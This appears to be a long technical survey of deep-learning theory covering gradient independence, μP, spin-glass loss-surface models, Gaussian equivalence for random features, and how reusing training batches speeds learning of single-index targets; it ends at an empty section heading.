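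Freeness is the counterpart of independence for large matrices. When W and D are free, the average diagonal entry of WᵀDW (where Wᵀ is the transpose of W) approaches the average diagonal entry of WᵀW times that of D, and similar rules cover longer products. Together, these rules determine how strongly the network stretches or shrinks a small change in its input in every direction. Researchers had already used such calculations to choose starting weights, which helped them train networks as deep as 10,000 layers, but they had assumed freeness and checked it only numerically.

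W and its transpose remain dependent under the principle, so it does not contradict the counterexample. Freeness describes what matrices do to a typical direction. When the output weights are random and independent, the backward signal starts in a typical direction, and its average squared size is the same whether the backward pass uses W or an independent copy. In the counterexample, the backward signal starts as a list of ones. Multiplying D by this list returns the slopes unchanged, with all their dependence on W, whereas random signs would have scrambled them.

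Yang makes no claim about trained weights, and the proof does not carry over to them directly. A single gradient step changes the output weights in proportion to the last layer's activations, which depend on all the earlier weights. The output weights are then no longer independent of the earlier weights, so they fail the Simple GIA Check.

### Training makes the contributions add up

If a neuron has 10,000 inputs, each +1 or -1, and weights of +0.01 or -0.01 with random signs, the products of weights and inputs also have random signs. A sum of 10,000 independent signs is typically about 100 in magnitude, so the neuron's total is typically about 1 in magnitude.

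When the network trains on this input, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. To increase the total, training therefore raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers those on negative ones. If every weight moves by 0.0001, or 1 percent of its size, all 10,000 changes push the total for that input in the same direction, and it rises by 1. Changes that were independent of the input would alter the total by only about 0.01. A theory that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the change by a factor of 100, and this factor grows as the square root of the number of inputs.

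The effect carries over to other inputs in proportion to their overlap with the training example. If a new input matches the old one in 60 percent of positions, 6,000 of the changes push the total up and 4,000 push it down, so the total rises by 0.2. That is still 20 times what independent changes would typically produce.

Coherent updates also explain why the learning rate, the size of each training step, has to depend on the width m. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* shows that, in the usual setup, a learning rate proportional to 1/√m changes the last hidden layer noticeably in one step. But the change is correlated with the output weights, so the output grows as √m. Lowering the rate to 1/m keeps the output finite but leads back to the constant-kernel limit, where the network doesn't learn features. Yang and Hu propose dividing the output by a further √m, rescaling the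 first layer, and keeping the learning rate constant. They call this the maximal update parametrization, or μP, because every layer then learns as fast as it can without the signals growing without bound.

### How feature-learning theories keep the correlation

To describe training under μP, Yang and Hu write the signal into a middle layer as the effect of the original random weights plus the effect of every update so far. With one example per step and a learning rate of 1, the signal at step t is

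h_t = W x_t - Σ_(r<t) c_r d_r (x_r·x_t)/m,

where W holds the starting weights and x_t the activations arriving from the layer below. For each earlier step r, d_r is the backward signal (multiplied by m) and c_r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The overlap (x_r·x_t)/m is an average over neurons, and it approaches a fixed number as the width grows. The theory can therefore keep the coherent part of every update by storing past signals and their overlaps, without tracking the weights one by one.

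The term W x_t also needs care, because after a step the activations x_t depend on the transpose of W through the earlier backward pass. To isolate this effect, Yang and Hu first analyse an artificial training method in which the backward pass uses an independent copy of the starting weights. In the limit, the first backward pass is the same as in ordinary training, as the earlier theorem implies, but the second forward pass differs.

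The difference is easiest to see in a linear network. After one step, the activations from the layer below are x_1 = u + aWᵀd_0, where u is the part that does not involve W and a is a number. Multiplying by W gives Wu + aWWᵀd_0. As in the counterexample, the squares of the weights add up, so WWᵀd_0 is approximately d_0 plus Gaussian noise. The artificial method produces the noise but omits the copy of d_0. Once training begins, the gradient independence assumption therefore gives wrong results even for networks that passed the check.

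The full theory restores that copy at every step, and its nonlinear version calculates the copy's size. Although the theory no longer treats weights as independent of the signals they carry, neurons within a layer still behave independently, as in the mean-field limit. The theory applies to a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity, so it does not establish how wide a network must be for a long training run.

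Keeping these correlations matters for performance. Yang and Hu computed the limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers to represent each word, and for a task of recognising characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinite-width network with feature learning beat the one with a constant kernel. It also beat finite networks, whose performance moved closer to its own as they grew wider. In the constant-kernel limit, the learned representations of American cities and states were essentially random.

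However, μP itself assumes that updates stay well aligned with the signals they later multiply. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports measurements in which this held only very briefly at the start of training. An update usually averages over a batch of B examples. For any one example, the update contains that example's own contribution, which is fully aligned, and the other examples' contributions, each weaker by a factor of about √C, where C is the number of inputs to the layer. If the other contributions have random signs, they sum to about √(B/C) times the aligned part. With 1,024 inputs and a batch of 102,400, this interference is ten times as large as the aligned part. With four times as many inputs, it is five times as large. The strength of an update then depends on width in a way μP does not account for. Early in training, high correlation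 between the examples' contributions masks this dependence, but the correlation falls as training continues.

### Spin glasses and the loss surface

The most ambitious use of the assumption that weights and signals are independent was an attempt to explain why gradient descent rarely gets stuck. A network's loss could have many local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that in large networks, almost all local minima are about equally good.

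They started from an exact formula. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output,

f = c Σ_p x_p A_p w_p,

where c is a constant, x_p is the input at the start of path p, and w_p is the product of the weights along it. A_p is 1 if every neuron on the path is switched on, and 0 otherwise. In reality, the inputs and weights determine which neurons are on. Choromanska and colleagues instead modelled each A_p as a coin flip with the same probability ρ, independent of the inputs. They also gave every path its own independent Gaussian input. One of the networks in their experiments had 100 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, which makes 50,000 paths to each output. The theory assigns 50,000 independent values to those paths, but the network has only 100, each shared by 500 paths.

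With some further assumptions about the weights, the loss becomes the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose spins are irregularly aligned. Mathematicians had already worked out where the minima of this energy lie. For large systems, they lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible value, and the number of minima outside the band shrinks exponentially with size. Above the band there are only saddle points with many downhill directions, from which gradient descent can escape. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that training large networks should reliably lead to good minima, and that searching for the very best one would take exponentially long and often lead to overfitting.

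They acknowledged that the connection relied on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions" and that real networks contain strong dependencies. They still tested the predictions by training 1,000 networks at each of several widths on shrunken MNIST images. The losses varied less from run to run as the width grew, and small networks were more likely to end up in poor minima. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500, so finding a slightly lower training loss mattered less in larger networks.

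These results support the conclusion about large networks, but they are weak evidence for the spin-glass model. The networks had one hidden layer, so they had two layers of weights. For two layers, the model's energy is a quadratic function on a sphere, which has a single pair of opposite minima rather than a band of them.

The spin-glass model gets the quality of the minima roughly right but their shape wrong. Choromanska and colleagues computed the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction, at each solution of networks with up to 100 hidden neurons. At most about 1 percent of the directions curved downwards, as the theory requires. But they also described the minima of large networks as highly degenerate, with many directions that are almost flat. Spin-glass minima have very few such directions. Even at the top of the band, where the minima are flattest,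 only about 0.06 percent of directions have less than a hundredth of the average curvature.

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked in *Open Problem* whether anyone could drop some of the seven assumptions. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, dropped five and weakened the other two. He also pointed out that the original assumptions removed the target values from the spin-glass loss, so a network would have the same loss surface whatever it was supposed to learn.

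Kawaguchi kept the assumption that the path switches A_p are coin flips independent of the inputs and weights. Averaging over them replaces every A_p with the constant ρ, which turns the ReLU network into a linear one. He had proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is a global minimum. (With two or more hidden layers, there can still be saddle points with no direction of negative curvature, where training may slow down.) Under the independence assumption, the same result holds for ReLU networks.

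This assumption removes the nonlinearity that makes ReLU networks hard to analyse. A neuron with a weight of 1 outputs 1 when it receives +1 and 0 when it receives -1. If its switch is instead an independent fair coin, its average output is 0.5 or -0.5, half the input in each case. Kawaguchi called the assumption unrealistic, and *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), which extended the spin-glass approach to another architecture, states that the original assumptions do not hold.

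A network with one hidden neuron shows that the result does not carry over to real ReLU networks. Suppose its output is a·max(0, wx) and it is trained on a single example with x = 1 and target 1. If w is negative, the neuron is off, the output is 0, and small changes to either weight have no effect, so gradient descent starting at w = -1, for example, never changes the weights. Every such point is a local minimum where half the squared error is 0.5, although a = w = 1 would reduce it to 0. In the averaged, linear version, the output is proportional to awx, and gradient descent can escape from any point except a = w = 0.

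## Can random features be replaced by Gaussian noise?

Random features can often be replaced by Gaussian noise if the goal is only to predict the size of the model's errors. Mathematicians have proved this when the numbers of inputs, features and training samples grow in proportion. When features and samples grow as the square of the number of inputs, the replacement predicts the wrong errors for some simple targets, though adding a few non-Gaussian variables corrects the predictions. Even a theory that predicts these errors perfectly can be a poor guide to a network that learns its features, because random features cannot adapt to the task.

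### Why freezing the features makes training linear

In the random-feature model, the hidden weights of a network keep their random starting values, and training changes only the output layer. With d inputs and p hidden neurons, the output is

f(x) = Σ_j θ_j s(w_j·x),

where the w_j are fixed and the θ_j are trainable. The "features" are the outputs of the hidden neurons, s(w_j·x). According to *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (2026), Rahimi and Recht introduced the model in 2007 as an approximation to kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples.

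The output is a nonlinear function of x but a linear function of θ. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error over n examples, in very small steps, therefore gives

df(x)/dt = -(1/n) Σ_i K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) - y_i),  with  K(x, x') = Σ_j s(w_j·x) s(w_j·x').

K contains no trainable weights, so it never changes. The outputs on the n training examples therefore obey n linear equations with constant coefficients, and there is no closure problem.

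When every weight is trainable, K becomes the neural tangent kernel, which is the sum, over all the weights, of the derivative of f(x) times the derivative of f(x'). This kernel generally changes during training, but if the weights barely move, f stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights,

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x)·(θ - θ_0),

and K stays close to its starting value. The network then behaves like a random-feature model whose features are the derivatives ∇f_0(x). Theorists call this lazy learning.

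*Weak Correlations as the Underlying Principle for Linearization of Gradient-Based Learning Systems* (Shem-Ur, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this behaviour to a lack of correlation between the first and higher derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. A single training step changes the output by a series of terms. The linear theory keeps the first term, which involves only first derivatives. The next term multiplies each second derivative by the two matching first derivatives and sums over all pairs of weights, and later terms do the same with higher derivatives. Each of these sums is, up to scaling, a correlation, so it is small if the higher derivatives vary from weight to weight independently of the first derivatives.

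The two-weight network from earlier sections shows what this means. Put m copies side by side with output f = (1/√m) Σ a_i w_i, and let e be the output minus the target. One step with learning rate η gives exactly

f_new = f - ηKe + η²e²f/m,  with  K = (1/m) Σ (a_i² + w_i²).

The linear theory drops the last term, which comes from the second derivatives and is proportional to Σ a_i w_i. Because of the factor 1/√m in the output, 10,000 neurons can produce an output of 2 with a correlation of only about 0.02 between a and w, so the dropped term is tiny. In the mean-field limit, the same output needed a correlation of 0.89, and the last term is η²e²f, which is the same size at any width.

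Shem-Ur and colleagues prove that, for a small enough learning rate, a properly scaled model follows its linear approximation over any fixed number of steps if and only if these correlations vanish as the model grows. For wide networks, the gap between the model and its approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, and it does not build up over training if the linear model's error decays exponentially. They also suggest that the missing correlations may be why constant-kernel models do worse than ordinary wide networks on real data. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show which correlations would help.

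### Gaussian equivalence

Predicting the errors is hard even when the features are frozen. The p features are not Gaussian, and they depend on one another because they are all functions of the same d inputs. For most losses, the trained weights have no explicit formula and are defined only as minimising the training objective.

Gaussian equivalence is the claim that the training and test errors stay the same if Gaussian variables with the same means and covariances replace the features. For Gaussian inputs and random w_j of length about 1, the replacement for s(w_j·x) is

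b_j = μ_0 + μ_1 w_j·x + μ_2 z_j,

where z_j is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every feature and every sample. If Z is a standard Gaussian variable, μ_0 is the average of s(Z), μ_1 is the average of Z s(Z), and μ_2² is whatever variance remains. For ReLU neurons the three numbers are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. About 73 percent of a feature's variance is then a linear function of the input, and the theory treats the other 27 percent as noise.

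The input x completely determines the nonlinear part of each feature, but treating that part as noise works because different features share so little of it. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. The linear parts of two features are correlated by roughly that amount, and the quadratic parts by roughly its square. For d = 200, these correlations are about 0.07 and 0.005. With only a few hundred features, the correlation between quadratic parts is too weak to matter, apart from a shift that all the features share.

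Several groups had used the equivalence as a conjecture before Hu and Lu proved it for a broad class of convex losses in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020). (A convex loss has no local minima other than its lowest points.) Their proof adapts Lindeberg's method, which proves the central limit theorem by replacing the terms of a sum with Gaussian ones, one at a time, and showing that each replacement has little effect. Hu and Lu instead replace the training samples one at a time, changing all p features of a sample at once.

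Swapping one sample's random features for Gaussian ones barely changes the expected training error. When the model is fitted to the other samples, its weights are independent of the sample left out. Its prediction on that sample is a sum of p small terms, none of which dominates, so it is nearly Gaussian, with nearly the same variance whether the features are real or Gaussian. The loss depends on the sample's features only through this prediction, so putting back either version of the sample changes the minimum by almost the same amount on average. Ignoring logarithms, each swap changes the expected training error by at most about p^(-3/2). The number of swaps is proportional to p, so together they change it by at most about p^(-1/2). A further argument, which tracks how the minimum responds to small additions to the loss, extends the result to test error.

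The theorem requires d, p and n to grow in proportion. It also requires Gaussian inputs, a single-index target, a strongly convex penalty on the weights, and an odd activation function s, which rules out ReLU. This last condition seems to be needed only for the proof. In Hu and Lu's simulations with 200 inputs and 600 samples, the errors with ReLU features were already very close to those of the Gaussian model.

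### Squared errors can hide a failure

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied what happens when the numbers of features and samples are proportional to d² instead. With d = 50 inputs, there are 1,275 independent quadratic functions of the input (the squares and pairwise products). Fifty samples are far too few to learn a general combination of these, but the model can learn a good deal about it from 1,250. The quadratic part of each feature now matters and no longer behaves like separate noise.

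A Gaussian model can allow for this by giving every quadratic function its own Gaussian variable, shared across the features. This reproduces the covariances but not the dependence between functions of the same input. For example, if u is a unit vector, (u·x)² - 1 is uncorrelated with u·x but completely determined by it, whereas the Gaussian variables that replace them are independent.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two targets, using 50 inputs, 1,250 samples and ReLU features. The first was the single-index target

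y = 1 + 2H_2(u·x) + H_3(u·x),

where H_2(t) = (t² - 1)/√2 and H_3(t) = (t³ - 3t)/√6. The second was a random polynomial with the same total amounts of quadratic and cubic terms, but with random coefficients spread over all the inputs. The Gaussian theory makes the same prediction for both. They trained with either squared error or hinge loss (a standard loss for classification), and tested with either squared error or the fraction of wrong signs. For the random polynomial, the prediction was right in all four combinations. For the single-index target, it was right only when training and testing both used squared error.

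A simpler model shows where the difference comes from. Let the features be all the quadratic functions of the input, so that the predictor can be written

f(x) = (xᵀBx - tr B)/√2,

where B is a symmetric matrix of trainable weights and tr B is the sum of its diagonal entries. The target has the same form with a matrix B*, scaled so that its variance is 1. Ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, gives a B equal to αB* plus a remainder spread thinly over many directions. On a new input, the remainder acts as Gaussian noise with some standard deviation σ.

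If B* is itself spread over many directions, the target is a sum of many small squared terms, and the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian. The target and the prediction then behave like G and αG + σG', where G and G' are independent standard Gaussians, as the theory assumes. For the single-index target H_2(u·x), B* has only one direction. There is nothing to average, so the pair behaves like

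(G² - 1)/√2  and  α(G² - 1)/√2 + σG'.

The squared Gaussian, which statisticians call a chi-squared variable, survives in the prediction however large d becomes. Suppose α is 0.8 and σ is 0.4:

| Quantity on new inputs | Gaussian theory | Single-index target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Predictions with the wrong sign | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Predictions above zero | 50% | 39% |

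The mean squared error is (1 - α)² + σ² in both cases because it depends only on variances and covariances. The other two quantities depend on the shape of the distribution. A non-quadratic training loss also depends on that shape, so it can lead to different weights.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern for linear models trained directly on non-Gaussian inputs. With 30 two-peaked inputs and 50 samples, a matching Gaussian model predicted the test error correctly under squared loss, even though the distribution of the trained model's outputs was visibly non-Gaussian. The prediction failed when the loss also included some absolute error.

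They also propose a general criterion for when the output is Gaussian. Let μ be the trained weights averaged over many possible training sets. The output on a new input x is then approximately x·μ plus independent Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian only if x·μ is. The derivation rests partly on a conjecture, but the resulting distribution matched their experiments, including one on MNIST digits where the Gaussian prediction failed. It also fits the quadratic example, where x·μ is α times a chi-squared variable. A researcher who checked Gaussian equivalence using only squared error could easily miss this kind of failure.

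### Adding a few non-Gaussian directions

The repair that Wen and colleagues propose is to keep the directions that the target depends on exactly as they are and make everything else Gaussian. For a single-index target, feature j becomes

μ_0 + μ_1 (w_j·u)(u·x) + μ_2 (w_j·u)² H_2(u·x) + Gaussian terms,

where μ_2 is now the average of s(Z)H_2(Z) and the Gaussian terms are independent of u·x. The replacement now has one non-Gaussian variable, H_2(u·x), shared by all the features. A target that depends on r directions needs r(r + 1)/2 of them, or 15 for five directions. This number does not grow with d, so the methods that theorists use to solve Gaussian models still work.

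They used two rounds of sample swapping to prove that the repaired model gives the right training and test errors in the limit. The proof assumes smooth losses and polynomial neurons whose linear part weakens as d grows, so it does not cover the ReLU features and hinge loss in their first experiment. The evidence for that case is that the repaired model's predictions agreed with the simulations.

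The correction also affects when a model can fit its training data perfectly. In classification with completely random labels, a random-features model can fit the data once it has about half as many features as samples. This threshold moves when the labels depend on a hidden direction. Wen and colleagues measured it with 50 inputs and 60 trials at each setting. Their measurements closely matched the corrected theory and differed from the Gaussian one.

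To use this method, a theorist must know which directions to keep. In a theoretical model, the definition of the target specifies them, but for a real dataset someone would have to find them. If the numbers of features and samples grow faster than d², the method must also keep higher-order terms.

Data that fall into clusters cause similar failures. If half the inputs are centred on a point m and half on -m, their distribution along m has two peaks, which no single Gaussian can reproduce. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single Gaussian with the right covariance gave the wrong test error when the target was correlated with the cluster structure, or when the clusters had different covariances. Using one Gaussian per cluster helps only sometimes. In one model, a classifier trained with squared error on the real data was statistically indistinguishable from one trained on matching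 Gaussian clusters, yet its error on real test data differed from the error predicted using the Gaussian clusters.

### What frozen features cannot learn

These repairs make the theory describe the random-feature model more accurately, but they don't change what the model can learn. When the numbers of samples and features are proportional to d, it can learn only the linear part of a target, and when they are proportional to d², only the linear and quadratic parts. This is true even if the target depends on a single direction, because the model cannot align its features with that direction.

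Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, compared random features with trained networks on tasks designed to expose this limit. Both models had one hidden layer with 5d neurons and had to distinguish two classes of d-dimensional inputs. In the first task, one class was standard Gaussian noise, and the other was the same except for extra variance along a hidden direction u. Trained networks learned this with a number of samples proportional to d. With that many samples, random features did no better than guessing as d grew, and they needed about d² samples to learn the task.

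Gaussian equivalence predicted the accuracy of the random features at the smaller sample size almost perfectly. There was nothing wrong with the theory in that regime; it was an accurate theory of a model that could not do the task. (With about d² samples the equivalence failed as well, possibly because the extra variance creates one dominant direction among the features, which is also the direction needed to solve the task.)

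The second task, the spiked cumulant model, removes the difference in variance. Both classes have mean zero and the same covariance, with variance 1 in every direction. Along u, however, inputs in the second class equal

0.95g + 0.30z,

where g is +1 or -1 with equal chance and z is standard Gaussian noise. A histogram along u would show two clear peaks, but the learner doesn't know u. Since the distributions are symmetric, the first cumulant that differs is the fourth, which is 0 for the Gaussian class and about -1.65 for the other. No linear or quadratic function of the input has a different average in the two classes.

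With unlimited computing power, a number of samples proportional to d is enough to tell the classes apart. Székely and colleagues show that a wide class of efficient algorithms needs about d², assuming a standard but unproved conjecture about what such algorithms can do. Trained networks succeeded with on the order of d² samples, while random features did no better than guessing. Some of the trained networks' hidden neurons aligned closely with u.

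This failure follows from the counting argument above. With about d² samples, random features can learn a quadratic function, but telling the classes apart requires a fourth-degree one. For 100 inputs, there are about 4.4 million independent fourth-degree terms, compared with 5,050 quadratic ones. If the same argument holds for fourth-degree functions, random features would need on the order of d⁴ samples, although the experiments did not use that many.

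Székely and colleagues also varied how far the hidden weights could move in networks trained to distinguish simple artificial images with sharp edges from Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. Lazier networks, whose hidden weights moved less, needed more data, and the laziest failed even with 20,000 samples of only 20 pixels each. This suggests that the gap comes from the frozen features rather than another difference between the two kinds of model.

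The spiked cumulant task is artificial, and giving both classes the same covariance makes it as hard as possible for random features. Classes of natural images also differ in their means and covariances, which random features can use. But higher cumulants matter for natural images too. Székely and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing them from each class of the CIFAR-10 training images lowered the test accuracy of several deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

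Once the features have been trained, a Gaussian description can still be useful if it includes the direction they have learned. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) analyses a network after one training step on its hidden layer. To a good approximation, each neuron's weights move along Σ_i y_i x_i, the direction in which the inputs correlate with the target, by an amount proportional to that neuron's output weight. For a given dataset, the hidden weights are still Gaussian, but with extra variance along this direction. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related approximation throughout training, replacing part of each update with a Gaussian one while keeping the directions determined by the target. Like the repair for fixed features, both approaches treat a small number of directions separately from the rest, whereas the mean-field theories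 described earlier allow the whole distribution of neurons to change.

### Random features as a baseline

The best defence of these models is that they explain a good deal without feature learning. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) say that lazy theories explain when deep networks are trainable, why they favour smooth functions, and how the loss can come to fall as a power of the amount of data or the size of the network (a neural scaling law). But they also point out that in the simplest of these theories, the representations inside the network do not depend on the training target.

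Random features also reproduce double descent, in which the test error rises as the model grows, peaks near the point where it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Wen and colleagues found this in simulations, where some models also fitted noisy training labels perfectly and still made good predictions. Their features were frozen, so neither effect requires feature learning. This would be much harder to show with fully trained networks. Researchers still use the model to get exact answers to new questions. For example, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) applies it to weak-to-strong generalization, where a model learns from the labels of a weaker one and outperforms it.

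Gaussian equivalence can also be useful for trained features if they stay fixed while a new output layer is fitted. Wen and colleagues cite numerical studies in which Gaussian models accurately predicted the errors of linear predictors built on trained networks' features and on real data. These predictions start from the measured covariance of the features, so they don't explain how the network learned those features.

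I think a random-feature baseline is most informative when it fails. If a trained network and a random-feature model perform equally well on a task, their accuracy is no evidence that the network's learned features helped. In the spiked cumulant task with about d² samples, the random-feature model scores about 50 percent, so any higher accuracy in a trained network must come from changes in its hidden weights.

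## What goes wrong when every training step is assumed to see fresh data?

Practitioners often train a network on the same examples many times, but most theories of how networks learn features assume that every step uses new ones. These theories describe one-pass training well, but for multi-pass training they can overestimate the data a network needs by a factor of a thousand or more, because they leave out the information the weights keep about each example.

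### What fresh samples buy

Suppose the inputs x have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the target is a single-index function y = g(z), where z = u·x and the unit vector u is the hidden direction. In one-pass training, the current weights w depend only on earlier samples, so they are independent of the next input. Given w, the neuron's sum w·x and z are therefore jointly Gaussian. If w has length 1, their correlation is the alignment α = w·u, which fully determines their joint distribution. The average change in α at the next step therefore depends only on α, so one equation describes how the neuron learns the hidden direction.

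Hermite polynomials show how fast α grows. Without the scaling factors used earlier, the polynomials of order 1, 2 and 3 are H_1 = z, H_2 = z² - 1 and H_3 = z³ - 3z. If two standard Gaussian variables have correlation α, the average product of H_k of one and H_k of the other is k!α^k, while the average product of polynomials of different orders is zero. So if the lowest-order term in the target is H_k, a neuron's correlation with the target starts out proportional to α^k, and the gradient that increases α is proportional to α^(k-1).

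This k is the information exponent from the earlier growth equation, which is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E[g(z)H_k(z)] is not zero. It is 1 for tanh(z) and z³, because both correlate with z, and 2 for z². It is 3 for z³ - 3z, because subtracting 3z removes the part of z³ that correlates with z. With 5,000 inputs, random weights typically have an alignment of 0.014, so the gradient for z³ - 3z starts at about 0.0002 times its strength near full alignment.

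The steps also have to be small. A step of size γ on one sample raises α by about γα^(k-1) on average. It also adds random components that lengthen w, and rescaling w to length 1 then lowers α by about γ²dα. The gain exceeds the loss only if γ is below about α^(k-2)/d, which is d^(-k/2) at the start. For k of 3 or more, dividing the starting alignment by the gain per step gives about d^(k-1) steps, each with its own sample. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved this rate in 2021, and Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, derive it from a more general analysis. Training takes on the order of d samples when k = 1 and d log d when k = 2. For z³ - 3z with 5,000 inputs, it takes on the order of d², or 25 million, samples.

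### Staircases and leaps

Targets with several hidden directions can be easier to learn than their highest-order term would be on its own. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on only three of the d ±1-valued inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃. One-pass training can learn z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ from a number of samples proportional to d, but it cannot learn z₁z₂z₃ alone from that many.

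The lower-order terms help because learning each one helps the network learn the next. The term z₁z₂ pushes on a neuron's weight for z₂ with average strength E[z₁s'(w₁z₁)], where w₁ is the neuron's weight for z₁ and s' is the slope of its activation function. This average is zero while w₁ is zero. The term z₁ makes w₁ grow, so the average becomes nonzero and the weight for z₂ starts to grow too. The term z₁z₂z₃ can then push on the weight for z₃ in the same way.

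A target has the staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks in the mean-field limit, this property is necessary for one-pass training to succeed with order d samples. It is also sufficient, apart from exceptional choices of the coefficients.

The leap exponent extends this idea to targets with missing steps. It is the smallest k for which some ordering of the target's terms adds at most k new coordinates at a time. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of 2. With Gaussian inputs, the leap also counts powers of a coordinate, so H_k(z₁) has a leap of k, the same as its information exponent. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjectured that one-pass training takes about d^(k-1) steps for a leap of k, or about d steps for a leap of 1. With 100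 inputs, z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone would take about a million steps, compared with about a hundred for the full staircase that ends in the same product. They also trained a network on a target with leaps of 4, 4 and 5 after its first coordinate. The loss fell in drops with long plateaus between them, as the theory predicts.

Abbe and colleagues expected reusing samples to help, and conjectured that the optimal number of samples would then be about d^(k/2), or roughly 350,000 for z³ - 3z with 5,000 inputs. This is the known limit for algorithms that use the labels only through averages of y times some function of the input. Each gradient in one-pass training with squared error uses the label this way.

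### Two steps on the same batch

In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) disproved that conjecture. In simulations averaged over 32 runs, they trained a single ReLU neuron with 5,000 inputs on the target z³ - 3z. When they used the same 15,000 samples at every step, the neuron's weights clearly correlated with the hidden direction after two steps. The weights had no detectable correlation with it when they drew fresh samples at every step, even though this used more data.

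The one-pass theory's 25 million samples are about 1,700 times the 15,000 that Dandi and colleagues used. Both theoretical counts omit constant factors, so this comparison cannot refute a conjecture about how the number of samples grows with d. Their theorem refutes the conjecture by showing that, for a large class of targets, two steps on a batch of order d samples are enough for the weights to correlate with the hidden directions, whatever the leap exponent. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, so it does not strictly cover the ReLU neuron in the simulations.

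Dandi and colleagues explain that once the model has some correlation with the hidden direction, another order d samples are enough to learn the target to any desired accuracy. One-pass training, which never reuses data, fails to find the direction in any fixed number of steps if its batches are much smaller than d³, which is 125 billion samples here.

### How the weights keep a trace of the label

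The first step moves the weights roughly along the average of y_i x_i over the n training samples. This average contains no information about u that survives as d grows, because E[yz] = 0. But it does contain each sample's own input, multiplied by that sample's label. When sample j comes back, its product with the average is

x_j · (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i ≈ (d/n) y_j + G.

The first term comes from sample j itself, since the squared length of x_j is about d. G is the sum of the contributions from all the other samples and behaves like Gaussian noise with variance (d/n)E[y²]. With 15,000 samples and 5,000 input dimensions, d/n is 1/3. For y = z³ - 3z, E[y²] = 6, so the first term has standard deviation 0.82 and G has standard deviation 1.41. On a fresh sample, the weights would produce only the noise.

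At the second step, the push towards u is the average of y z s', where the slope s' now depends on (d/n)y + G. Expanding s' in powers of this quantity gives averages of the form

E[y z ((d/n)y + G)^q].

For q = 0 this is E[yz] = 0. For q = 1 it is (d/n)E[y²z], which is also zero because y²z changes sign with z. For q = 2 the only surviving part is (d/n)²E[y³z], and

E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰ - 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ - 27z⁴] = 945 - 945 + 405 - 81 = 324.

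With d/n = 1/3, the average is 36, so the second step moves the weights along u even though the first did not. With a fresh batch, the term (d/n)y is absent. Each of these averages is then E[yz] times an average over the noise, and this product is zero. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) proves both limits for networks whose width grows in proportion to d.

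Reusing data therefore lets the network learn from powers of the label, even though the loss is unchanged. This takes training outside the class of algorithms that the d^(k/2) conjecture is based on. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that one-pass training with a modified loss can achieve the same gain. The prediction of 25 million samples thus depends on the loss as well as on the assumption of fresh data.

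Later proofs covered more of ordinary practice. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) showed a similar advantage for training on one sample at a time, repeating each sample instead of a large batch. Dandi and colleagues had seen this advantage only in simulations. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proved that, with reused batches, a two-layer network can learn any polynomial single-index target to low error from about d samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof trains the two layers separately and reuses batches on a particular schedule, so ordinary multi-pass training of all the weights at once remains open.

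### Why even targets stay hard

An even target such as z² gives z and -z the same label, so every function F of the label also takes the same value at both. E[F(y)z] is therefore 0 for all F, which rules out a nonzero correlation like E[y³z] = 324. Dandi and colleagues proved that, for such targets, training on a batch of order d samples does not find the target's direction in any fixed number of steps. In their simulations with the fourth Hermite polynomial, neither fresh nor reused batches produced a correlation.

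Other symmetries have the same effect. If the target is s(z₁) + s(z₂), exchanging z₁ and z₂ leaves it unchanged, so the network quickly learns the direction of their sum but not the direction of their difference. The product z₁z₂z₃ is the standard example of a target without a staircase. Flipping the signs of any two coordinates leaves it unchanged, so the network cannot learn it in a fixed number of steps even when training reuses data.

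### Following a sample through training

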